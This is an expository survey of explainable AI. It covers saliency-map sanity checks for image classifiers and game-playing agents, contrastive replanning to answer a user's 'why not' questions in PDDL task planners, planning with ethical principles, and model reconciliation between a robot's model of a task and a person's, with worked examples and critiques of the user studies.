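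The failures were less conclusive than they first seemed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had affected the result. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, trained and untrained networks may both produce a map of the digit, even if the saliency method works perfectly. They made pictures with two objects, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the correct label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the untrained networks' maps covered both objects. This was true of guided backpropagation as well as plain gradients.

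Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score because it looks different every time. A faithful map, however, may correctly stay partly the same. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake should remain dark on the map however much an experimenter scrambles the layers above. In their tests, guided backpropagation was better than plain gradients at predicting which parts of an image would affect the output when covered.

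Researchers still use the check, but with more modest aims. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats it as necessary but not sufficient, although Yona and Greenfeld's results suggest that even a failure needs further examination. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other measures because of the shortcomings Binder and colleagues identified. The check can still give a useful warning, as it did in *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection. After the network's final layer was randomised, Grad-CAM's maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. The correlation was still high, at 0.75, for SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Much of what SmoothGrad displayed therefore came from the photograph and not from what the network had learned about disease.

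### Why left rather than right?

Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation check to agents that played four Atari games. Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps depended very little on the output layer, which produces the final action scores. This is a serious weakness if the maps are meant to explain a choice between actions.

The two-pixel example shows how a blur map can fail to show that choice. The map's formula adds up the changes in all the action scores, including changes that raise or lower every score equally. In the kind of network that Huber and colleagues studied, each action's score reflects both how promising the situation is and how good that action is. A pixel such as x₁ may affect only how promising the situation is.

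A method called SARFA, by Puri and colleagues, concentrates on one action. It first converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

It then measures Δp, the fall in the chosen action's share when a patch is blurred. To avoid giving credit to patches that mainly affect the other actions, it also calculates a number K, which is 1 if the balance among those actions stays the same and smaller if it shifts. The saliency of the patch is

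2KΔp / (K + Δp).

In the example, the share of "left" is 0.73. Erasing x₁ leaves it unchanged, so x₁ gets a saliency of 0. Erasing x₂ reduces it to 0.38. K is 1 because there is only one other action, so the saliency of x₂ is 0.52. SARFA therefore highlights x₂, the pixel that affected the share of "left". Huber and colleagues found that focusing on a specific action this way also solved the problem with the output layer.

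SARFA still compares the chosen action with all the alternatives together, whereas a contrastive question usually has one foil. The obvious solution is to map the difference between two scores:

∂(S_left − S_right) / ∂x = (0, 3)

This gives x₁ no weight and x₂ all of it, which is the correct answer to "why left rather than right?" in this small case. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It makes the labels compete by using the gradients of every label's score, not just the score of the label the network chose.

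Even a perfect difference map would show only where the relevant pixels are. If someone asks why the paddle in Breakout went left instead of right, the map might highlight the gap in the bricks. The agent could be aiming for the gap, or the network could be using it as a landmark to locate the paddle. These two reasons lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when the gap is somewhere else.

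A map also can't show how several facts combine. A second cause can hide the first, as with the low battery that would have sent the delivery robot back anyway. If a wet-floor stand and a closed door are both in view and either is enough to turn the robot back, blurring just one doesn't change the decision, so both stay dark on the map. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) study this sort of problem in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, using data whose correct labels follow from known "and" and "or" rules. Every saliency method they had analysed missed some necessary information in at least some cases.

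### Exploring and debugging

Atrey and colleagues recommended keeping saliency maps as an exploratory tool, a source of ideas to test by other means. There is a good case for that use.

Greydanus and colleagues built agents with a known flaw to test whether saliency maps would reveal it. They added "hint pixels" to the screen that showed the move a strong player would make, and trained agents to copy that player. Control agents saw random hints instead. Both kinds played well, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In the saliency maps, the flawed agents clearly focused on the hints, unlike the control agents.

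The maps also helped 31 students judge which agent had the more robust strategy. The students first watched videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, and 48.4% chose the agent with the useful hints, while 35.5% chose the control agent. After they saw the same videos with saliency maps, 25.8% chose the agent with the hints and 58.1% chose the control.

Maps can also help find a fault that nobody planted. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to be tracking the corridors but not the ghosts they needed to avoid. Greydanus and colleagues therefore looked at the rewards and found that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it. The lack of a direct penalty to learn from was a likely cause that the researchers could check.

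Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this process more systematic. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average these totals over many screens, and track the averages throughout training. Then they test whether the differences between agents matter.

In Breakout, agents trained with two related learning methods, DQN and QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. The DQN and QR-DQN agents' greater reliance on the bricks also appeared with three other ways of calculating saliency. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colours of the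 score and the surrounding wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

This is stronger support for saliency maps than the Breakout tunnel provided. The maps revealed a weakness that the agents' scores had not shown, and an intervention in the game confirmed it. But the finding concerns what a whole group of agents depends on, and does not explain why one of them moved its paddle left at a particular moment.

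Beylier and colleagues also studied a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, which had to press whichever of four coloured buttons matched a display. When the buttons were always in the same place, their saliency was low, perhaps because the agent could rely on sensing its own joints. Their saliency was significantly higher for agents trained with moving buttons, which fits the idea that the original agents had memorised the positions. Moving the buttons for one of the original agents would test this more directly than comparing agents with different training.

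Saliency maps have helped train robot arms even when the maps look wrong to people. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained arms to imitate human demonstrations. During training, they laid unrelated pictures over the camera images, most heavily where saliency was low, so that the policy would learn to cope with unfamiliar surroundings. They then had a real arm put a soft toy into a cup after they changed the background or added clutter. The success rate fell below its normal level by an average of 71 percentage points with ordinary training, 18 with pictures laid evenly over the images, and 5 with overlays guided by saliency maps.

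The maps often didn't match what people would consider important. While one arm was lifting a metal nut, for instance, the saliency moved away from the nut. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the policies also use the arm's position, several cameras and, in some cases, earlier images. A camera view may be unimportant at times because the same information is available elsewhere. Some of that information is visible only inside the network, where researchers who study the internal features of robot policies look for it.

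The policy with the most intuitive maps was a simple one with no memory of earlier images. In a simulated task where two arms had to pass a hammer between them, its maps highlighted sensible things such as the handle of a box. With the map-guided training, it succeeded in 46% of attempts against the usual background but only 5% against unfamiliar ones. A more advanced policy, whose maps made less sense to people, succeeded in 89% and 58% of attempts, respectively. An engineer who chose between the two by their maps would have picked the less robust one. However, the policies differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that intuitive maps are a bad sign.

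## A task planner that answers why-not questions by replanning

A task planner can work out what would have happened if an agent had gone right instead of left, because it has a model of what each action does and can plan again with the alternative included. A saliency map can mark the pixels that favoured left over right, but it can't show the outcome of going right. Krarup and colleagues used replanning to answer all seven types of question that people had asked about their animated plans. If someone asks why a plan lacks a certain action, the system makes another plan that includes it and shows the two side by side.

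### Describing the task to a planner

Krarup and colleagues write a planning problem as a pair, Π = ⟨D, Prob⟩. The domain D lists the available actions and the kinds of facts and quantities that can occur. Prob describes one task: the objects involved, the initial state, the goal, a way of calculating a plan's cost, and any facts that become true at set times whatever the planner does.

Each action has preconditions, which must hold for the robot to perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers usually write this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Version 2.1 allows actions to take time, so a condition may have to hold at the start of an action, at its end or throughout. A plan with a shorter total duration counts as better unless the user specifies another measure.

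This example uses the hospital robot and invented numbers. The robot is in the lobby with medicines for Ward 4, and the door at the end of the east corridor opens only with a card.

| Action | Preconditions | Effect | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to Ward 4 by the lifts | robot in lobby | robot at Ward 4 | 90 |
| Drive to Ward 4 by the east corridor | robot in lobby, has card | robot at Ward 4 | 50 |
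| Drive between lobby and reception | robot at either one | robot at the other | 20 |
| Collect card | robot at reception | robot has card | 10 |
| Hand over medicines | robot at Ward 4 | medicines delivered | 5 |

The goal is to deliver the medicines. The cheapest plan is to take the lifts and hand them over, which takes 95 seconds. In PDDL2.1 the corridor action looks like this:

```
(:durative-action drive_east_corridor
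  :parameters (?r - robot)
  :duration (= ?duration 50)
  :condition (and (at start (robot_at ?r lobby))
                  (over all (has_card ?r)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (robot_at ?r lobby)))
               (at end (robot_at ?r ward_4))))
```

### "Why don't you use the east corridor?"

A nurse who asks this wants to know why action A is not in the plan. In Krarup and colleagues' system she would choose that form of question from a menu and fill in the action, since the program does not interpret free speech. The system turns her question into a constraint φ, which here is that the plan must include the corridor drive. It then builds a hypothetical model

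Π′ = Π × φ,

defined so that every plan for Π′ is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ.

Ordinary planners have no setting for "include this action", so the system has to write the constraint into the model itself, a step called compilation. For this type of question it invents a new fact, has_done_A, which is false at the start. It adds the fact to the effects of A and to the goal:

effects′(A) = effects(A) ∪ {has_done_A}

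G′ = G ∪ {has_done_A}

Only A can make the new fact true, so any plan that reaches the new goal must contain A. In the example, the system would add "(at end (has_done_east ?r))" to the effects of the corridor action and add that fact for this robot to the goal.

The same planner now solves the altered problem. The robot drives to reception (20 seconds), collects the card (10), returns to the lobby (20), takes the corridor (50) and hands over the medicines (5), for a total of 105 seconds. A separate checking program, VAL, confirms that this plan would also work in the original model. The interface then displays both plans, colours the added, removed and rescheduled actions, and gives the difference in total time, here 10 seconds. It doesn't explain this difference, but the nurse can work out from the plans that the corridor saves 40 seconds while fetching the card takes 50.

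She can then ask a follow-up question about the new plan, such as why the robot collects the card. To remove an action, the system adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it to be true at the end. Both constraints now apply:

Π″ = (Π × φ₁) × φ₂

This time there is no plan, because the corridor drive requires a card and the robot has no other way to get one. Krarup and colleagues' system would report only that the planner found no plan. They left explaining such failures to other work. Fouilhé and colleagues' planning tool answers "Why is the task unsolvable?" by listing goals that conflict. A similar answer for the nurse would be that the robot can't both use the corridor and skip the card, but she would still have to be told about the locked door.

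### Keeping the planner and model that people already trust

Cashmore, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service*, describe an early version of this system as a wrapper around an existing planner. They had safety-critical work in mind, such as drilling for oil, where the people who authorise a plan have probably tested their planner and model and would not accept an explanation based on different ones. The check against the original model is important for the same reason, because a mistake in the compilation could produce an attractive alternative that the robot could never carry out.

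The resulting explanation is a justification in Miller's sense. It is faithful to the model but doesn't describe the planner's search. This limitation matters most when the planner doesn't guarantee the best plan. Suppose the lifts took 110 seconds instead of 90. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found might still choose them, for a total of 115 seconds, and replanning in response to the nurse's question would then find a plan that was 10 seconds faster. The only reason for the original choice would be that the planner hadn't found the faster plan. Krarup and colleagues count this as a benefit, because the user can adopt the better plan. They describe the exchange as a negotiation, which may end with the user accepting the first plan or a later one, or rejecting them all.

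The user and the planner also have to share a vocabulary. They may disagree about how long an action takes, but they need the same names for actions, objects and facts. The nurse can't ask why the robot didn't wait for the floor to dry if the model has no action for waiting. "Why does it take so long?" is difficult too, because none of the compilations limits the time between two actions. Krarup and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into a series of simpler ones, which the user has to work out. If the user is wrong about what the actions do, seeing another plan may not reveal the mistake, and researchers have developed other methods for that case.

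### "Why A rather than B at this point?"

A question about a particular moment needs a different compilation. Suppose the original plan is ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and the user would have done b instead of aᵢ. The system keeps everything before aᵢ, puts in b, and calculates the state that results. This becomes the initial state of the hypothetical model. If another robot is still driving at that moment, the system adds its arrival as a fact that will become true at the right time. The planner then finds a way from there to the original goal, which gives

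⟨a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, b, a′₁, …, a′ₘ⟩.

Krarup and colleagues demonstrate this in a small warehouse, where two robots called Tom and Jerry must move two pallets. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can unload a pallet there, and it can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. In the original plan, which takes 20.0 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. At one point Tom is preparing a shelf right next to a pallet that needs moving, so a user asks why Tom doesn't load the pallet instead. Jerry is already carrying the other pallet, so if Tom loaded this one, neither robot could prepare a shelf. With no shelf ready, neither could ever unload.

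The other compilation gives a different answer to nearly the same question. If the user asks why the plan never has Tom load that pallet, the planner can choose when he loads it. Tom prepares both shelves first and then comes back for the pallet, and the plan takes 23.5 minutes. "Impossible" and "three and a half minutes longer" are both correct, but they answer different questions. Someone who asks "Why doesn't Tom take that pallet?" may not realise that they need to choose between the two questions.

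Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni (2018) had already run into this problem with a delivery task in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*. Two trucks were to carry two packages to different places. The user wanted to keep one truck in reserve, so she suggested loading the second package into the first truck. When the planner replanned from the start with that action required, it swapped the packages and still used both trucks. Planning from the point just after the suggested action produced a plan with one truck.

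Keeping the earlier part of the plan fixed can make the new plan slower. In another version of the task, one of the drivers started a long walk away from the trucks. The plan with one truck no longer needed this driver, but the system had kept the walk, so the truck waited and the deliveries took 186 time units. When Borgo and colleagues replanned the parts before and after the suggested action separately, the walk disappeared and the total fell to 104. They warn that the plan this method produces can also fail to reach the situation the user had in mind, and they leave open how a program could tell which parts of that situation matter.

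### Plans that follow a suggestion without using it

A planner can satisfy a constraint in a way that makes the answer useless. In Cashmore and colleagues' version of the warehouse, a user asks why Tom drives away from a pallet instead of picking it up. In the hypothetical plan, Tom picks up the pallet, puts it straight back down and drives away. This plan takes 3.5 minutes longer than the original, but the extra time doesn't show whether Tom should have delivered the pallet.

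The user therefore follows up by asking whether Tom should have taken the pallet to its destination. The system now requires Tom to unload it there, and the new plan takes only 1.5 minutes longer than the original. But Tom still drives away from the pallet on the first visit, prepares the other shelf, and comes back for the pallet later, so the follow-up answer no longer addresses the moment the user first asked about.

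Krarup and colleagues tried to force the suggested action to do something useful. Their stricter compilation marks every fact that the action helps to bring about, passes the mark on to the effects of later actions that rely on those facts, and requires at least one marked fact to be part of the goal. They tested it on the question of why Tom never prepares shelf 4, which no pallet needs. With the ordinary compilation, Tom prepares the shelf, nobody uses it, and the plan takes 23.0 minutes. The stricter compilation produces a 29.0-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again on the way to its real destination. Preparing the shelf is now formally part of the delivery, but the plan would still be valid without the whole detour.

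In cases like this, the suggested action may have no sensible use, and the best answer would be to say so. Proving that it has none would require searching through many combinations of redundant steps. Krarup and colleagues also question whether every suggestion should serve the stated goal, since a user may want to know whether the plan has room for an extra errand.

Cashmore and colleagues point out that the two plans can also differ in ways unrelated to the question. A planner that starts again may send a different robot or reorder unrelated deliveries, and the interface highlights all these changes alike, so the user has to work out which of them follow from the foil. Sometimes this is easy. At one point in the original warehouse plan, Tom drives to an empty shelf for no apparent reason. When the system forbids that move, Tom has to make a delivery instead to avoid blocking Jerry's way,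 and the plan takes 3.5 minutes longer. In a plan with hundreds of steps, the reason for such a move would be much harder to spot.

### How long the answers take

This kind of conversation is practical only if the planner can solve the altered problems quickly. Krarup and colleagues tested this on three kinds of problem from international planning competitions: scheduling the crew of a space station, moving and stacking crates, and running lifts in a large building. They took four problems of each kind and generated ten random questions of each of the seven types for every problem, which gave 840 altered problems. The planner, POPF, had three minutes to solve each one, or six for the questions about one especially hard problem.

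It solved 754 of them. The median increase in planning time was under four seconds for each of the 12 original problems, but the effect of individual questions varied far more. On the hard crate problem, one question added 117 seconds to the search and another cut it from 245 seconds to almost nothing. A constraint can rule out good plans, but it can also remove a part of the search where the planner would have got stuck.

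Some of the failures probably occurred because no valid plan existed. The planner solved none of the 20 questions about removing an action from the two simplest crew schedules. Those schedules are short and easy to plan, so the removed actions may well have been essential. The planner could not prove this before its time ran out, so a user could not tell whether a plan was impossible or just hard to find. The experiment also excluded questions that the planner could prove impossible, so the results don't show how well it recognises an impossible foil.

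The random questions also exposed weak plans. One question, which replaced a single action in the hard crate problem, shortened the plan from 256 to 171 time units. If a random change can improve a plan by a third, a user's "why not?" will sometimes be justified, and on harder problems it would be risky to assume that the original plan is better than the user's alternative.

Krarup and colleagues also asked 12 questions in a row about each of 30 problems, adding each new constraint to the earlier ones. With five minutes per question, the planner answered all 12 for 20 of the problems, but four or fewer for three of them. They found no significant rise in planning time from one question to the next in 26 of the 30 problems, though a test on so few steps could easily miss a rise. The failures seemed to come from single constraints that made a problem suddenly much harder.

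### What 20 users thought of the comparisons

In a second user study, Krarup and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in the warehouse and to question the plan until they were satisfied they understood it. Ten used the full system, which highlighted the differences between plans and their costs. The other ten could ask the same questions but saw the new plan next to the old one without highlighting. The full-system group asked an average of 5.1 questions in 24.2 minutes, and the other group asked 3.7 in 21.1 minutes.

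Everyone then used a five-point scale to rate statements about how satisfying the explanations were. The median rating was 4 with the full system and 3 without the highlighting. Krarup and colleagues interpret these ratings as "somewhat agree" and "neutral", but elsewhere they say that 1 meant "strongly agree", which would reverse the scale. The participants' comments suggest that a higher score was better.

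The difference between the groups is less certain than the p-value of about 0.0000001 implies (t = 5.57). With 20 independent people, that t would give a p of about 0.00003, so the analysis seems to have treated each person's ratings of several statements as if they came from different people. The study measured satisfaction and did not test whether participants understood the plan. Both groups could ask contrastive questions and see the resulting plans, so the comparison shows the value of the highlighting but not whether replanning helps.

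The comments are more informative. Participants in the full-system group liked seeing how a change affected the plan, but they also wanted the reasons, which they had to work out themselves from what the system showed them. One asked for an explanation "showing the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided". Others wanted an explanation in a sentence, or a picture of what the robots were doing.

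### Asking about a robot's ethical principle

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) extended the method to questions about right and wrong. Their example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which Frank, a former jewel thief, persuades his robot carer to help him return to burglary. He wants to impress a woman called Jennifer, and he might ask the robot, "Why are we performing a heist rather than buying Jennifer flowers?"

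To answer, the planner needs a model that gives each action and fact a positive, zero or negative moral value. The system can then restrict plans to those that satisfy one of three principles.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | it contains no action that is bad in itself | remove the bad actions |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable final state is better than the one it leads to | make the best reachable state the goal |
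| Do no harm | it does not cause any bad fact that holds at the end | record which bad facts the plan has caused, and forbid them at the end |

One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway train will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which would send it towards one person instead. Under the do-no-harm principle, the planner leaves the lever alone. A railway worker asks why it didn't pull the lever and requests a plan that does so while still satisfying the principle. No such plan exists, so the system drops the ethical constraint, makes a plan that pulls the lever, and reports that this plan is impermissible because it would cause one person's death. When a foil is impossible, this response is better than reporting that planning has failed, because it identifies the obstacle.

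If the worker asks again and selects utilitarianism, the system answers that pulling the lever is permissible because it saves more lives. It still describes leaving the lever alone as permissible under do-no-harm. Each verdict correctly applies its principle, but comparing them doesn't show the worker which principle to follow.

In an online experiment, participants read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem and a reason for it based on one of the principles. Half the versions discussed only pulling the lever, while the others also discussed leaving it alone. Participants then predicted the robot's judgement of a different case, in which the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge. Of the 300 people recruited, 245 remained after the researchers excluded anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30.

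The predictions depended strongly on the principle, and people who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had read the deontological one. Both groups had read that pulling the lever was permissible, so the difference must have come from the reasons. This is good evidence that a short explanation can give people a mental model that carries over to a new case, at least for simple principles and familiar dilemmas.

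Discussing both options made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may have worked out the missing half for themselves. Similarly, in the experiment with the robot in the university entrance hall, including an alternative that nobody had asked about did not improve people's predictions. Neither experiment let participants choose the foil.

### Speed, distance and other continuous quantities

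Real robots must also handle quantities that change continuously, such as speed and battery charge. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, adapted the method to PDDL+, a version of PDDL that includes continuous processes and events that happen automatically when their conditions are met.

One example is a car that has to travel at least 30 units of distance and come to rest within 50 units of time. The planner can raise or lower the acceleration a in steps of 1, between −1 and 1. The speed v and distance d then follow from

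dv/dt = a and dd/dt = v.

In the original plan, the car accelerates for one time unit, cruises at a speed of 1 until time 31, and brakes to a stop at time 32. A user asks why it stops accelerating at time 1 rather than later. The system then requires the car to stop accelerating later, and in the planner's new plan it accelerates for two units, cruises twice as fast, and finishes at time 18. There was no good reason for the original choice. Even the new plan was far from the best, because another of the three planners Sarwar tested solved the original problem in 11.0 time units.

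Another of Sarwar's examples shows that an explanation can mislead if the new plan isn't checked against the original model. A user asks why the car doesn't accelerate again at time 1. To allow this, Sarwar left the acceleration limit out of the new action, and the planner found a plan that takes only 12 time units but reaches an acceleration of 2, which the original model forbids. The correct answer is that the car was already at its limit, but the comparison makes it look as if the planner had missed a much faster plan.

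Impossible foils are also harder to identify here. With continuous quantities, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists, so a planner's failure to find one may not mean that none exists. Sarwar therefore uses the tool dReach, which slightly relaxes the numerical conditions in the model, in this case by 0.01. The relaxed model allows everything the original allows and a little more, so if the car can't reach the goal within a certain number of steps in the relaxed model, it can't in the original either.

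When a user asked for a plan without any braking, dReach took 1.3 seconds to rule out every plan of up to 20 steps. When the user allowed the planner to lower the acceleration only once, rather than twice as in the original plan, dReach took 67 minutes to rule out plans of up to 13 steps and had not finished checking longer ones after 48 hours. Such a result proves that no plan exists within the step limit, without showing why. In the second case, a person can see at once that the car needs two reductions, one to stop speeding up and another to slow down.

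## A robot and a supervisor with different models of the task

The nurse who asked about the east corridor may not have known that its door needs a card. Replanning could show her a slower plan with a stop at reception, but it couldn't identify the fact she was missing. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) use "soliloquy" for an explanation given only in terms of the planner's own model. This may be enough for an expert debugging the planner. Other people often picture the task differently, so a plan that follows from the robot's model can still look wrong to them.

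Their alternative is model reconciliation, in which the robot compares its own model with the one it thinks the person has, and tells the person about some of the differences. Let Mᴿ be the robot's model and Mᴴ its estimate of the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and C*(M) is the cost of the best plan in M. The robot's plan π* is the best in its own model, but the person can see a better one, so C(π*, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ). An explanation E is a set of changes to Mᴴ, all of which must agree with Mᴿ. It is complete if

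C(π*, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E),

which means that the person, after learning E, can no longer find a better plan than the robot's. The smallest such set is a minimally complete explanation.

In the nurse's model, the corridor plan takes 55 seconds and the robot's plan to use the lifts takes 95. To explain its choice, the robot only needs to tell her that the corridor requires a card. With that fact added to her model, the corridor plan takes 105 seconds, and the lifts become the best option in her model too.

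### Why the robot tucks in its arm

Chakraborti and colleagues' main example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. This isn't obvious to a person working with it. The robot has to carry a block from one place to another, and the two models differ in three ways.

| Action | Robot's model | Person's model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | needs the arm tucked and the torso lowered | needs neither |
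| Tuck | tucks the arm and lowers the torso | only tucks the arm |
| Crouch | lowers the torso | lowers the torso |

The robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. The supervisor expects the same plan without the tuck, so the tuck looks like a wasted step.

Three facts could change the person's mind: moving requires a tucked arm (the arm rule), moving requires a lowered torso (the torso rule), and tucking the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect). If every action counts as one step, one can check every combination of these facts.

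| Facts the person learns | Best plan in the person's model | Is the robot's plan as good? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | No, the tuck looks unnecessary |
| Arm rule | 4 steps | Yes |
| Torso rule | 4 steps | No, it seems to leave the torso up |
| Tuck effect | 3 steps | No, the tuck looks unnecessary |
| Arm rule and torso rule | 5 steps | No, it seems to leave the torso up |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | 4 steps | Yes |
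| Torso rule and tuck effect | 4 steps | Yes, but crouching looks just as good |
| All three | 4 steps | Yes |

The arm rule alone is the minimally complete explanation. But it is no longer complete if the person later learns the torso rule, because she would then expect the robot to tuck and crouch separately. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation, the smallest one that remains complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. In their example, it consists of the torso rule and the tuck effect.

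By Chakraborti and colleagues' definition, the arm rule with the tuck effect would do equally well, and it seems the better answer. Someone who knows only the torso rule and the tuck effect would think the robot could crouch and drive off with its arm out, which the robot's model forbids. That explanation still meets the definition, which requires only that no other plan looks better than the robot's, not that the person knows how to operate the robot safely.

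The one-fact explanation also does poorly in an intervention test. If engineers rebuilt the robot so that it could move with its arm out, it would still have to lower its torso. Tucking would be one of two equally short ways to do that, so the planner might well produce the same plan. The arm rule is true of the robot's model, but the algorithm selects it because the person doesn't know it, not because the plan depends on it alone.

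### Searching for the smallest explanation

To find these explanations, a program writes each model as a set of short statements, such as "move has precondition arm tucked" or "the block starts at location 1". It starts from the person's model and tries the changes that would bring it closer to the robot's, first one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. For each altered model, it finds the best plan and checks whether the robot's plan is equally good. It stops at the first model where it is. To save time, it first tries changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the best plan for the altered model.

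The search for a monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and moves toward the supervisor's, looking for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave out. The explanation consists of the rest. In the Fetch example, the robot can leave out the arm rule or the torso rule but not both, and it can never leave out the tuck effect. If leaving out a set of differences makes the explanation fail, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, and so 1,024 possible models, this reduced the number of models examined to between 32 and 128.

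Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning problems. They used copies of the robot's model, with some preconditions and effects deleted at random, in place of real people's beliefs. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three facts and took 12 to 127 seconds to find. The monotonic explanations contained three to five facts and took 5 to 18 minutes. In delivery problems with only five differences, even the minimally complete explanations needed four or five facts, so the search could leave out little.

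The time rose steeply with the number of differences, from 18 seconds with three differences to almost two hours with ten in one block-stacking problem. Most of the computation goes into finding the best plan for each altered model, so the researchers also tried quicker checks, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. In two delivery problems, the quick version stopped at three facts when a complete explanation needed five, so a person given the quick version may still see a better plan.

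The definition may be too strict in requiring the best plan, and Sarwar doubts that explanations generally need an optimal one. It also assumes that people plan as well as the robot. A person who knows every relevant fact may still not see that a plan is the best, and more facts won't help her.

### A test with rescue maps

A year later, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot searches a building after a disaster while its commander waits outside with the old floor plan. Rubble has blocked some routes and collapsed walls have opened others, so the robot may take a path that looks strange on the commander's map.

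In the first experiment, participants played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the plan, the true map and the commander's outdated map, and explained the plan by marking corrections on the outdated map. Twelve people had to make the plan look correct and optimal to the commander, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had the same task but were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

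The second group's instructions came close to defining a minimally complete explanation, so the experiment shows that people can produce one on request. In their book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) take the result as a sign that people often produce such explanations naturally, which seems too strong. Participants agreed more readily that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added notes in their own words. Some of these notes compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives, as an answer to a contrastive question would.

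In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's plan and could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. They then judged whether the plan was optimal or merely workable, or declined to judge. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. To discourage guessing, the researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. Participants could earn a bonus of up to $10.

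Most people who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly, and most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But no group judged the plans without explanations, and the right answer was "optimal" whenever participants received a complete explanation, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have done well. Better evidence comes from maps where some participants saw an incomplete explanation, which showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best. The researchers report that people generally judged these correctly too. It is unclear how they counted 382 cases that required explanations, since 27 people with 12 maps each could produce only 324.

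All the differences were also visible as marks on a map. A correction about what an action does, such as the effect of the tuck action, may be harder to absorb.

In the experiment, the robot could also deal with a mismatch by following a plan that the commander already expected. This avoids the explanation but can raise the plan's cost. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while plans that needed no corrections had a cost of 16. People still asked for an explanation of these last plans about a third of the time, although the plans were already optimal on their own map. The researchers attributed this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of working out the best route.

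### Showing that a particular foil fails

Model reconciliation treats "Why this plan?" as "Why this plan rather than any other?" If the person says what she expected, the robot only has to compare its plan with that alternative, called the foil. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gives the example of a Mars rover that returns to its lander before going to take a rock sample. The operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover has to recharge first, because it can take a sample only when its battery is above 75%.

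They assume that the operator's model is correct but incomplete. The rover might not know whether she knows about the 75% threshold, the similar thresholds at 25% and 50%, or the limits on its storage. It considers a lattice of models with its own, the most detailed, at the bottom. Each step up removes one kind of fact. Her model must be one in which her suggestion works, because otherwise she wouldn't have made it.

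The rover can then prepare its answer for the least detailed of these models. Removing details can make an impossible plan look possible, but not the reverse. So if the 75% threshold is enough to rule out the foil in that model, it is enough in all the more detailed ones, and the rover doesn't need to find out exactly what the operator knows. However, the rover may tell her something she already knew.

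With several foils, finding the cheapest set of facts that rules them all out is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. Sreedharan and colleagues use a greedy shortcut that repeatedly picks the fact p with the lowest value of

C(p) / number of remaining foils that p rules out,

where C(p) is the number of changes to the person's model that the fact involves. They tested this on five kinds of planning problem. In rover problems with four foils, an explanation of everything missing from the person's model would have involved about 193 changes on average. The smallest adequate explanation involved 10.9 and took 204 seconds to find, while the greedy method's involved 11.4 and took 49 seconds. When there was only one foil, a single kind of fact was always enough.

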